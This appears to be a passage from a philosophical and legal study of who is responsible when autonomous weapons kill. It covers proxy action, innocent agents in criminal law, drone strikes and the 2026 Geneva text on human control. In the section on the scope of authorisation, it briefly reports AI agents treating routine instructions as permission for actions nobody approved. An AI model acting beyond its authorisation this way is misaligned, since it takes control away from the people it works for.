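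The spokesperson mechanism can therefore explain the official standing of a killing, but not how a commander comes to have killed someone whom her soldiers shot. Because the state has authorised the army and the army has authorised the soldier, other people treat his shot as an act of war by that state rather than a private murder. This matters a great deal when asking whether the state has broken a treaty or owes compensation, but less when asking whether a human being decided that this person should die.

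Ludwig also points out that many verbs apply only to someone who brings about the result without another agent in between. Nobody can butter her bread by getting someone else to butter it. "Shoot" seems to be such a verb, but "bomb" does not, since people naturally say that a president bombed a city. "Kill" is somewhere in the middle. This is a reason not to settle the question by asking what a commander "did", because the answer changes with the verb while her part in the attack stays the same.

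### Who can be a proxy

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's work and adds restrictions. He holds that a proxy action consists of two events, the principal's authorising and the proxy's carrying out, and that both parties act intentionally. Copp went wrong, in his view, by treating the principal's action as made up of what the proxy does, which leaves out the authorising. Three conditions have to hold:

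- The principal must have the power she passes on. Someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it.
- The proxy must be an agent who accepts the role. A dog is not its owner's proxy, although the owner may have to pay for the damage it does.
- The proxy must keep within the limits of the power. If she goes beyond them, the act is hers and not the principal's.

Garcia-Godinez argues that the first condition rules out murder by proxy, because nobody has the power to commit murder and so nobody can transfer it. If Brian kills Scott because someone ordered him to, Garcia-Godinez considers it loose language to say that the person who gave the order killed Scott by proxy. He answers the objection that mafia bosses authorise killings all the time by saying that their authorisations have no force outside the gang. Similarly, a player in a board game may authorise another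 player to buy a country for her, but she has no claim to the country when the game is over.

On this view, a commander can act by proxy when her soldiers bomb a lawful target, because states have the power to fight lawful wars and can delegate it down the chain of command. If she orders the same soldiers to bomb people who are surrendering, she is not acting by proxy. Hobbes would have said that the killing was hers alone, at least if the soldiers had promised to obey. Garcia-Godinez accepts that she can still be responsible in other ways. But someone who orders a murder seems at least as closely connected to it as a house owner is to a sale made on her behalf, so his account can't be a complete theory of how people act through others. It is better understood as a theory of when an act rightfully counts as the principal's own.

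It is also unclear how a proxy action can be wrong if nobody can authorise a wrong. In Garcia-Godinez's example, an owner and an estate agent are both to blame for selling a house they know to be defective. They do something lawful, selling a house, in a wrongful way. But he also mentions a private prison company's mistreatment of prisoners among the wrongs for which the members of a state or a corporation may have to pay. If mistreating prisoners is a wrongful way of running a prison, then a massacre might be a wrongful way of carrying out an attack, and the line he draws at crimes becomes hard to defend.

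Himmelreich defines proxy action much more loosely, as an act that someone is an agent of but does not perform. This definition doesn't require authorisation, acceptance or lawful power, so it covers a mafia commander who forces a subordinate to steal a ring. Garcia-Godinez would exclude that case, both because nobody can authorise a theft and because a man under threat has not freely taken on a role. Himmelreich's definition fits the common thought that the commander stole the ring through the subordinate. Its weakness is that we can apply it only if we already know who the agents of an act are, which is what is in dispute for an autonomous weapon.

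### Tool or proxy

Suppose first that the weapon is not an agent. It then can't accept a role, so it can't be a proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense, and whoever uses it is using a tool. The commander who sends it out performs the attack herself, just as Jim breaks the window himself when he uses his ball-shooting machine. Her critics would welcome this in one way, since she could not attribute the attack to the machine. But an operator who presses "approve" would also perform the strike as much as one who aims and fires. A rule that humans must perform their attacks would then not exclude any machine, however independently it operates.

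Suppose the weapon is a minimal agent, with something like beliefs and intentions. The difference between performing and authorising then returns, because the weapon performs the attack. But the argument that the human must be the agent no longer works, because it ruled out Jim's machine on the ground that the machine had no mental states. The commander may still be an agent of the attack, since an act can have more than one agent, but showing this would take a different argument. The obvious one is that she authorised the attack, and on the strict account authorisation requires a proxy who has accepted the role.

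In 2018 Himmelreich denied that the ball-shooting machine was an agent. In his 2019 article on autonomous weapons, he assumed that these weapons are minimal agents, which form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what they do. He compared such a weapon to a subordinate soldier. He also suggested that a commander may in some sense be the agent of a bombing that she does not perform, which would make the bombing a proxy action by his earlier definition.

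These views are compatible. Jim's machine fires when Jim tells it to and decides nothing, whereas a weapon that patrols an area and sometimes holds its fire is a more plausible candidate for agency. Machines in between are harder to classify. Programming a drone to patrol is not very different from ordering a weapon to patrol, yet in Himmelreich's 2018 paper the pilot who programs the patrol may perform it herself, while in the 2019 article the weapon performs the attack that follows from the commander's order.

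His reasons for treating the weapon as an agent make the line harder to draw. He said we might ascribe beliefs to a computer system because its internal states play the right role, or simply because describing it that way is efficient. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen is already efficient. If efficiency is enough, the drone on its programmed patrol probably has beliefs too, and then it is no longer clear that the pilot is the one patrolling.

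The most promising way to draw the line seems to be by how much the order leaves open. On this approach, a machine performs an act only if it has to settle something that matters to the person who gave the order, though this makes the difference one of degree. Himmelreich's 2019 argument doesn't need a line, because it bases the commander's responsibility on her control over the risk and not on her being an agent of the bombing. But he can't use the argument about Jim to show that she is an agent of what the later weapon does.

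For some acts, people can avoid the dilemma. When a ticket machine prints a ticket, the railway has sold one. Nobody needs to decide whether the machine is an agent, because the railway and its passengers accept the printed ticket as a sale. A machine's output can therefore have a status function even if the machine has no status role. Ludwig also recognises roles that people hold without accepting them, such as that of a prisoner of war, though he does not use these to explain proxies. But people can avoid the dilemma this way only for acts that depend on acceptance, such as sales and announcements, so this helps little with killing.

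### Committing a crime through another person

In criminal law, someone who persuades another adult to commit a murder is normally an accomplice. The killer commits the crime, and the law punishes the accomplice for her part in it. But if the killer is a small child or has no idea what he is doing, English law calls him an innocent agent and treats the person who got him to do it as the murderer.

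In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose, and the court held the mother guilty of murder. Neither the nurse nor the boy had agreed to any role in a killing, and the mother had never asked the boy to do anything. Someone can therefore be an innocent agent without meeting any of the conditions for being a proxy. Jewish law combines the two ideas. Its general rule, much like Garcia-Godinez's, is that nobody can be another's agent for a wrongful act, but the Talmudic sage Samma made an exception for an agent who does not act of his own free will.

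Some offences, such as careless driving, cannot be committed through someone else because the verb that defines them describes something the offender must do personally. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver had reasonably relied on the signals, so he was not careless. The conductor was careless, but he was not driving, and the court could not convict him of helping with an offence that the driver had not committed.

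For war crimes, the main text is Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under this article, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with someone else, or "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. The court's judges have interpreted it using a theory of control over the crime, which the German scholar Claus Roxin developed in the 1960s. On this theory, the people who commit a crime are those who control whether and how it happens. A person can have that control in three ways:

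- She carries out the crime with her own hands.
- She makes an essential contribution to a common plan.
- She controls the will of whoever carries it out.

Roxin counted leaders of certain organisations as committing crimes through other people. He reasoned that if members are so easy to replace that one person's refusal makes no difference, the leader's orders lead almost automatically to the crime. Judges at the International Criminal Court adopted this idea in the Katanga case in 2008. It remains controversial, and in 2012 Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert objected that the Rome Statute refers to acting through a person, not an organisation.

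Machines are easier to replace than soldiers, and most comply more automatically, so they fit Roxin's theory well in these respects. They don't fit the wording of the article, because a machine is not another person. This makes no difference as long as the machine is a tool, since a commander who uses it to murder prisoners commits the crime as an individual, just as she would with a rifle. The difficulty arises only when a machine is too independent to be a tool. It still isn't a person, and its independence weakens the claim that the commander controls the crime, because she decides whether there will be attacks but the machine's choice of target determines whether one of them is unlawful.

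The commander's state of mind is probably a bigger obstacle to convicting her. Article 30 of the statute generally requires that she mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. In the invented example of 100 missions, she knows the weapon will hit surrendering soldiers 3 times in 100, but she doesn't want this to happen and can expect it not to on any given mission. Treating the weapon as an innocent agent would not remove this obstacle, since the mother in the 1840 case was a murderer only because she wanted her baby dead. Other legal doctrines may handle this kind of risk better. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recommends the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill the gap.

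### How far an authorisation goes

Even a valid authorisation covers only some of what a proxy might do. Hobbes says that an actor binds the author as far as his commission goes, "but no further". Anyone who makes an agreement with an actor without knowing his authority does so at her own risk, and if he only pretended to have authority, he binds only himself. But when people give a representative authority "without stint", they own everything he does. A commander who tells a weapon to attack anything that looks hostile comes close to giving it such unlimited authority, and she is in a poor position to say afterwards that she never meant it to attack a farmer with a rifle.

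The words of an authorisation seldom settle its scope. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc* (1917), the Edison company had sent an agent, Fuller, to engage singers for recitals that would show how faithful its records were. The company said he could promise payment only for recitals that its dealers later agreed to fund, but Fuller engaged a singer for a tour without that condition. The court held that the scope of an authority depends on the whole setting in which the principal used the words, including what agents of that kind can customarily do. Since people who engage singers don't usually add such a condition, the company had to keep Fuller's promise.

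In that case the setting made the agent's authority wider than the company wanted, but a setting can also make authority narrower than the words of an instruction suggest. An assistant whose manager tells her to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday isn't authorised to delete them, even though nobody has forbidden it, but she doesn't need separate permission to open her email. No instruction lists every step, so she has to use the instruction's purpose and ordinary practice to work out which unlisted steps it covers.

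Altner and Rachar (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, describe Grace Paterson's account of when a principal is responsible for a proxy's act just as if she had performed it herself. On Paterson's account, the proxy must be authorised and must act in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective. Deleting the complaints fails the second condition, because it makes no sense given why the manager wanted them dealt with. But coherence without authorisation is not enough. An accountant who can see that a client would be better off selling her house still has no authority to sell it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had made this kind of mistake, taking routine instructions as permission for something nobody had approved.

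Garcia-Godinez treats blame and compensation differently. Both parties can be blamed for what they intentionally brought about together, unless one of them has an excuse, such as ignorance that was not her fault. The duty to compensate depends on whether the act stayed within the power granted. If a spokesperson makes a statement that her company authorised, and the statement does damage, the company has to pay. If she negligently departs from her instructions, she has to pay, though the company may also be liable if it supervised her badly.

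This division works because a spokesperson can pay, apologise and lose her job. It works badly when a weapon ordered to attack only legitimate targets bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander never authorised that attack, so by the same rule the weapon would have to compensate the victims, but it has no money and can't be made to care. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that the law of agency makes most sense if an agent is seen as an extension of the principal, but she also warns against distorting the established limits on what a principal has to answer for. One reason for those limits is that an injured person can usually seek compensation from the agent instead. She can't do that with a machine, so there is a good case for making the user, or the user's state, pay for unauthorised harm as well, much as owners pay for harm their dogs do. Feinberg's point about guilt still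 applies, however. Paying compensation for the deaths would not make the commander guilty of them. Her guilt depends on what she knew and how carefully she framed the order.

An authorisation can also end before the proxy has finished. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that lets its spokesperson talk about a new product and later forbids her to mention prices. She reveals them because she hasn't heard about the change, and he thinks the company may be able to avoid liability. That seems too generous to the company, which could have told her. Excusing a commander because she cancelled an attack in a message that the weapon never received would be even worse. A human proxy who is out of contact may realise that her orders no longer make sense, for instance because the enemy has raised a white flag. A commander who sends out a weapon that cannot recognise such changes has to allow for them when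 she gives the order.

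## Guns, artillery and drones as comparison cases

A person who fires a gun can't call back the bullet, so they must decide everything beforehand, as must a commander who sends out a weapon she can't recall. Weapons differ in how much is still undecided when they are fired or sent out. People who write about autonomous weapons usually compare them with something more familiar, such as a howitzer, a soldier or a remotely piloted drone.

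In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) says an expert archer has meaningful control over her shot because she senses the wind and waits for a lull before shooting. A novice who shoots rashly lacks full control, although he too draws the bow and lets go. Devitt adds that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the human decision and its consequences, and on what could affect the outcome in the meantime.

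### What is left to happen after the last human act

The table orders typical versions of five weapons by how much each must still do and determine after the last person has acted.

| Weapon | What is left to happen | What the human performs | What she authorises | What she can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | The bullet flies for a fraction of a second | She picks the target, aims and fires | Nothing | Nothing |
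| Artillery shell | The shell falls near a fixed point | The crew aims by numbers and fires | An officer authorises fire on that point | Only the shells not yet fired |
| Homing missile | The missile follows the target to which it has locked on | She picks the target and launches | The missile's steering | Usually nothing |
| Loitering munition that hunts | It circles, finds a target and dives | She sets the area and the type of target, and launches | An attack on whatever fits | The dive, if the radio link holds |
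| Automatic ship defence | It detects incoming missiles and fires at them, one after another | She sets its limits and switches it on | Fire at anything that meets the settings | The firing, if she reacts within seconds |

Ranking these weapons by time alone would give a different order. A long-range shell can be in the air for a minute or more, while an automatic gun on a ship may fire within seconds of detecting a missile. But the shell's aim point is fixed throughout its flight, whereas the sailor may have switched on the gun hours earlier with no particular missile in mind. Whether the weapon still has to select its target matters more than time.

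Long before computers, artillery crews carried out attacks that other people had decided on. A howitzer crew usually can't see its target. An observer reports the target's position, other soldiers calculate the angle and charge, an officer authorises the fire, and the crew fires the gun.

The term "loitering munition" covers two different kinds of weapon. Devitt groups loitering munitions with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which keep to a target that a human has selected. Sparrow describes one, LOCAAS, that would have searched for its own targets. The US Air Force designed it to search up to 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and to choose among three warhead settings.

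A weapon that does more on its own can give its operator more chance to stop an attack. A rifleman can stop nothing after she fires, while a sailor can switch off an automatic gun that defends her ship against missiles. She may have little time to do so, though, because a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres in about seven seconds. Seumas Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes on military ethics, finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that its operator cannot override instead of one that the operator can. One reason is that overriding a distant weapon requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

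### Who does what in a drone strike

Seumas Miller describes a strike by a remotely piloted drone in which several people take part:

1. A soldier on the ground sees a man digging and reports that he is planting a bomb.
2. A drone flies over, and members of its crew study close-ups from several angles. They correctly conclude that the soldier was right.
3. The commander of the crew orders the operator to fire.
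4. The operator fires, and the missile kills the man.

Real strikes often involve more people. When the drone is supporting troops, the clearance to attack may come from a controller who is with those troops rather than the crew. If the missile follows a laser, a sensor operator has to keep the laser on the target until the missile arrives, which can take twenty seconds or more. If a child walks into view, she may still be able to move the laser and send the missile into an empty field. The sensor operator is then the last person who can change the outcome, although she neither gave the order nor fired the missile.

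Seumas Miller calls the killing a joint action. Each person intentionally does her part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end, and all of them are jointly morally responsible for the man's death. Whether they are all officially responsible depends on the army's rules. Under those rules, only the commander might be responsible, since she accepted the crew's analysis and gave the order.

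Now suppose the man was a farmer clearing a ditch. The mistake was mainly the analysts', who neither fired nor authorised anyone to fire. They supplied the belief that both the commander and the operator relied on. Only the operator fires, and he may have contributed least to the decision. He still does more than press a button, because he can usually see the video and can refuse to fire. But he has to trust other people about what the video shows.

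Whether a human pulls the trigger is therefore a poor test of human control. If a machine replaced the operator and fired only on the commander's order, humans would still have judged what the man was doing. If a machine took over the analysis instead, as software that draws up target lists already does in part, a human would still press the button. A rule that a human must perform the attack would forbid the first arrangement and allow the second, although the first keeps more of the human judgement.

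The operator's judgement can still be worth protecting. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) argue in *Lethal Military Robots* that remote operators can make responsible decisions only if they control those decisions and are vividly aware of what is at stake, and that working far away at a screen can dull this awareness.

### Drones that fly the last stretch themselves

Ukraine is short of soldiers and conventional aircraft, and Seumas Miller notes that it has come to rely heavily on semi-autonomous armed drones. Many of its drones are small and cheap, and a soldier wearing video goggles flies them straight into the target. The radio link often fails just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill or building.

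Last-stretch guidance is meant to solve this. The operator marks a target on her screen while she still has a picture. The drone's software then tracks the target and flies the remaining distance, typically a few hundred metres to two kilometres. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

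A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the link has gone, the operator cannot call the drone off during that time, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle she marked. She has more control over whether she hits the vehicle she chose, but can no longer change her mind. The hit rate measures only that added control. It does not measure how often operators marked the wrong vehicle, or how often someone else came too close before the drone arrived.

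Both armies also use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The pilot steers the drone until it hits, although the cable limits where it can go and sometimes breaks. Armies can therefore deal with jamming either by keeping the pilot in control to the end or by handing the last part of the flight to a machine. Soldiers presumably choose between these methods mostly by what works.

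A drone that flies itself only for the last stretch is similar to a cheap homing missile. A human selects the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition. It would become a hunting weapon if its software also picked which vehicle to follow. Seumas Miller cites a 2021 UN report as evidence that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, selected and attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020, though what the drone did is disputed.

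### A shell does not choose

Sparrow concedes that a commander is as responsible for a merely unpredictable weapon as for a stray artillery shell. Royakkers and Olsthoorn similarly compare using unmanned weapons to dropping a bomb from high altitude.

Sparrow then objects to his own concession. Armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than "dumb" ones, yet if autonomy were just unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would have to be less reliable. He adds that sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but that the child might still do something else.

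This shows that autonomy differs from unpredictability, but not that autonomy is what matters for responsibility. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the law of war requires commanders to be able to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do, but does not require the weapons to have intentions. On this view, a commander who sends out a weapon more reliable than a howitzer is no less responsible than one who fires a howitzer, and may be more responsible because she had a better idea of what would happen.

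Even a reliable weapon will sometimes fail. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) compares such failures to the failure of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and somebody has to decide how much is enough by weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the danger of a weaker one. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a tolerance level. If a bridge met the standard and a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame.

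Some products can be judged against a standard only by their overall record. Suppose a malaria drug must cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is within that limit. Simpson and Müller still hold the company responsible for them, because it sells something it knows can do serious harm, but being responsible in this sense does not mean being at fault. They argue that the acceptable failure rate for autonomous weapons need not be zero either, as long as the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly. In the invented example of 100 missions, an officer who saw only one of the three unlawful strikes could not tell whether the weapon's failure rate was acceptable.

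Artillery is a weaker comparison when it comes to mistakes. Stray shells land in a pattern around a point that a human chose, so gunners can estimate the danger to a village two kilometres away and leave a margin. A weapon that picks its own targets can go wrong wherever something in its search area resembles a target, such as a school bus that looks like a troop carrier on an infrared camera. A margin around a single point would not protect the bus. Test results are also a less reliable guide than they are for shells, because the weapon's error rate depends on what is in the area, and the enemy has an incentive to change that with decoys.

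A commander can make an autonomous weapon much more like an artillery shell by restricting how she uses it. Seumas Miller thinks its unpredictability may be acceptably low if it cannot learn during a mission, carries a small explosive charge, flies only a few kilometres and operates where civilians left long ago, as in some trench warfare. Under those conditions, its mistakes would be about as easy to foresee as those of a shell. Over a city, they would be harder to foresee, and the commander could not excuse herself by pointing out that shells also go astray.

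Some failures involve no choice of target. Royakkers and Olsthoorn mention a robotic gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. They doubt that a commander can fairly be held responsible for such a fault, and ask whether the designers should be.

### A soldier can refuse and be punished

Armies already hold commanders responsible for people who make their own decisions, so Himmelreich compares an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem by distributing responsibility among people at different levels. In a passage that Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote, Schulzke adds that even a weapon that learns can do only what its original programming allows.

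Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, develops the comparison furthest. He says a military robot can pursue goals and follow rules under the supervision of someone with the authority to stop it or take over, but it cannot defend its conduct or respond to criticism as a responsible agent can. He compares the robot to a child raking leaves because a parent told it to. The child does most of the work, but the parent sets the goal and watches, so Nyholm says they are doing it together. In another example, a child carries the gun in a bank robbery while an adult accomplice supervises and would step in with orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, and Nyholm thinks the humans behind a military robot are responsible in the same way.

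One objection is that supervising something is not collaborating with it. On Seumas Miller's account of joint action, each party has the shared end partly because the other has it too, and he denies that machines can have such ends. If he is right, the robot is not a partner, but Nyholm's conclusion doesn't depend on its being one. Someone who sets a trained dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite, whether or not she and the dog were acting together.

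A more serious objection is that the supervisors in Nyholm's military cases may step in too late. The adult in the bank can intervene during the robbery. In one of the military cases, the officers stop using the robot if its performance doesn't serve their goals. In another, engineers update its software when the officers are unhappy with it. These measures may save people on later missions, but they don't help anyone the robot is attacking now. Nyholm himself recommends asking who can "start, take over, or, at least, stop" the robot, and nobody can stop a weapon that is on patrol and out of contact. He says his account is meant for technology that humans can control, and he accepts that losing control of it could create real responsibility gaps.

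A weapon also cannot refuse an order. An officer who orders a massacre has to find soldiers willing to carry it out, and some will refuse. Devitt imagines a weapon that aborts its attack because a child has walked into the building. This would be valuable, but the weapon would only be applying a condition that someone had given it. If that person didn't care about children and left the condition out, the weapon would continue the attack.

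In Simpson and Müller's summary of Sparrow, a commander is responsible for what happens when her subordinates obey her orders but not for what they do when they disobey. If a soldier disobeys, the army can blame him and put him on trial. Nobody can punish a machine, so there is no one to blame for what it does when it disobeys.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does lies with the humans who send it out. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and three others from his platoon took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman blames Green's leaders for keeping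 him on duty, but does not think their blame reduces Green's own guilt. An autonomous weapon has no guilt of its own, so Schieman treats it as a sophisticated tool. He concludes that its users will need more foresight and competence than soldiers have needed before.

Green's case is strong evidence that a commander is to blame for arming someone she has good reason to think cannot kill discriminately. But Green's leaders had plenty of warning, so the case is weaker evidence about blame when a weapon passes every reasonable test and then does something nobody expected.

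Simpson and Müller's examples have the same limit. They hold Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed, but he knew what would happen. They also discuss the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in England in 1993. They think nobody was fully responsible for his death, assuming the killers' parents couldn't have foreseen it. A well-tested weapon that does something unforeseeable falls between these cases, since somebody chose to arm it.

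Royakkers and Olsthoorn report a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Her consent partly answers Sparrow's worry that punishing her would be unfair, but it gives her no control over the weapon, just as agreeing to pay for everything a stranger breaks gives no influence over the stranger. Matthew Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) makes more promising use of the military hierarchy by treating the legal doctrine of command responsibility as a model for meaningful human control. The doctrine already requires effective control, so an officer is not responsible under it merely because she agreed to be.

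### A pilot can correct the flight

When a drone pilot moves a stick, an aircraft on another continent banks. In Himmelreich's terms, this is an extended action. Garrett and McCosker (2017), in *Non Human Sensing*, quote a description of flying with video goggles in which "what you feel is not displacement but extension". This feeling is weak evidence that the pilot is flying the aircraft, because people also feel that they caused movements which a machine has corrected. But the aircraft goes where she steers it, which is enough to show that she is flying it.

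Computers already control much of how an aircraft responds to the pilot's stick, and they control even more of a guided missile's flight. Someone might therefore argue that if the pilot performs her strike with this assistance, a person who launches an autonomous weapon also performs the weapon's strikes, with slightly more assistance.

A pilot who drops an unguided bomb on a bridge can't correct its flight, but nobody doubts that she bombed the bridge. So the natural objection, that a pilot can correct the flight and the user of an autonomous weapon cannot, can't be quite right as it stands. Devitt imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path a human has programmed, and says that a human does not control such an arrow, although it acts in line with human intent. That seems too strict, because the archer chose the target and the stabilisers make her more likely to hit it.

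Being able to correct the flight matters because it lets a person determine what the weapon hits. Choosing the target before release does the same. A pilot who steers a drone into a truck and a Ukrainian operator who marks the truck on her screen before release both perform the attack on that truck. Someone who sends out a weapon to find a truck without further input has not determined which truck it will hit. If the weapon is only a tool, we can still say that this person carried out an attack, as we might of someone who lays a mine. But the comparison with a pilot doesn't show that they performed the attack on the particular truck it hit.

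A working radio link would reduce the difference but not remove it. A user who can see which truck the weapon has found and call off its dive is supervising the attack and has a veto over it. A pilot who sees that she is heading for the wrong truck can also turn towards the right one.

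## What the rules on autonomous weapons ask of the human

Under some rules for autonomous weapons, being able to veto each attack would count as enough human control. Others require a person to start each attack, or to set limits before the weapon is deployed. None of the main texts requires that person to fire the weapon personally. The texts differ in what the person must decide and how long before the attack they may decide it.

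### Positive action and appropriate judgment

Article 36 demands a "positive action" to start each attack. Pressing "approve" or giving an order meets this standard, but letting a countdown run out does not. The standard therefore rules out a weapon that proposes a target and fires unless someone objects within ten seconds, even if the operator is watching the whole time.

Roff and Moyes asked in 2016 for "timely human action" and a potential for timely intervention afterwards. They also wanted a human order before the weapon moves on to another attack, so the strictness of their requirement depends on what counts as one attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks broadly, as acts of violence against the adversary. A single order would cover an hour's bombardment of a tank column if that is one attack. But if a month of patrols over a province could also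 be one attack, the requirement would exclude hardly anything.

The US Department of Defense avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement concerns design, but a separate provision gives everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon the same duty to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The revised definition of an autonomous weapon replaces "human operator" with "operator", but Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

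The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and American diplomats have said in Geneva that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A weapon must still complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Paul Scharre comments in an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

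### What the Geneva drafts asked for

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take. Several of them describe something a person has to do:

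- A human assesses the legal obligations, especially for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
- Those responsible limit the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.
- A human intervenes before the weapon significantly changes the parameters of its mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon can destroy or deactivate itself.

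None of these measures is a decision about a particular attack. Limiting the number of engagements makes sense only if a weapon may carry out several after one human act. The last measure doesn't require a veto either, because a timer that shuts the weapon down would satisfy it.

The draft also classed a weapon as autonomous even if a human had set the parameters of its targets. On this view, a human who sets a weapon to attack tanks helps to keep it under control, but the weapon still selects which tank to attack.

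Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few observers asked in January for stronger wording requiring humans to always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. There was also concern about the word "significantly", which would let a weapon make smaller changes to its mission without human approval.

### What states agreed in September 2026

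The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries joined the agreement. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, who quotes the paragraph in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks it leaves key questions open. Because the description depends on what a system can do, it might cover sensors and software that could contribute to an attack but are not weapons themselves.

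Hours before the adoption, the chair explained how the group understood "specific group of targets" in this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, the phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. It doesn't cover a category of targets from which the system selects. Directive 3000.09 similarly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or "specific target groups".

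Suppose one officer has found a tank company on a ridge and sends a weapon to destroy it. Another sends the same weapon to attack any tanks it finds in a valley. The first officer has selected the target, even if the weapon decides which tank to hit first. The second has only authorised the weapon to select one. This seems the right distinction, but it is hard to reconcile with the chair's other point, that only a system's capability matters. The weapon has the same capabilities in both cases, but the first officer decided more beforehand.

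The adopted text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law. The June draft had "human judgement and control", and delegations argued over the order of the words. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), explains the terms as Pakistan had defined them a year earlier. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on that judgement by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. Portugal, Pakistan and others preferred the June order because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control" in the adopted text. A state could now argue that the machine's own control system supplies the control, as long as a human has exercised judgement at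 some point.

Hankyoreh 21 also compared the final report with the June draft and found that several provisions had gone:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what the weapon does;
- a ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires;
- a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully;
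- a review of later changes to a weapon's targeting functions;
- a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously;
- a rule that a weapon in operation could not substantially change its targets or mission unless a human made or approved the change.

Israel opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require states to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States called the provision redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria replied that the provision only restated existing law and that no delegation had questioned it before. If Austria and the United States are both right, dropping the provision changed nobody's legal duties, although it removed a statement that campaigners could have held states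 to.

Dropping the last two provisions matters more for what a human has to do. The law of war does not explicitly limit how many attacks one order may cover, and these provisions would have set such a limit, or at least required a human to approve a substantial change of mission. The rule on mission changes may have survived in a weaker form. On the final day, Türkiye stated for the record that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", which suggests that the text still addressed the subject that evening. Türkiye added that "control and human judgement" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

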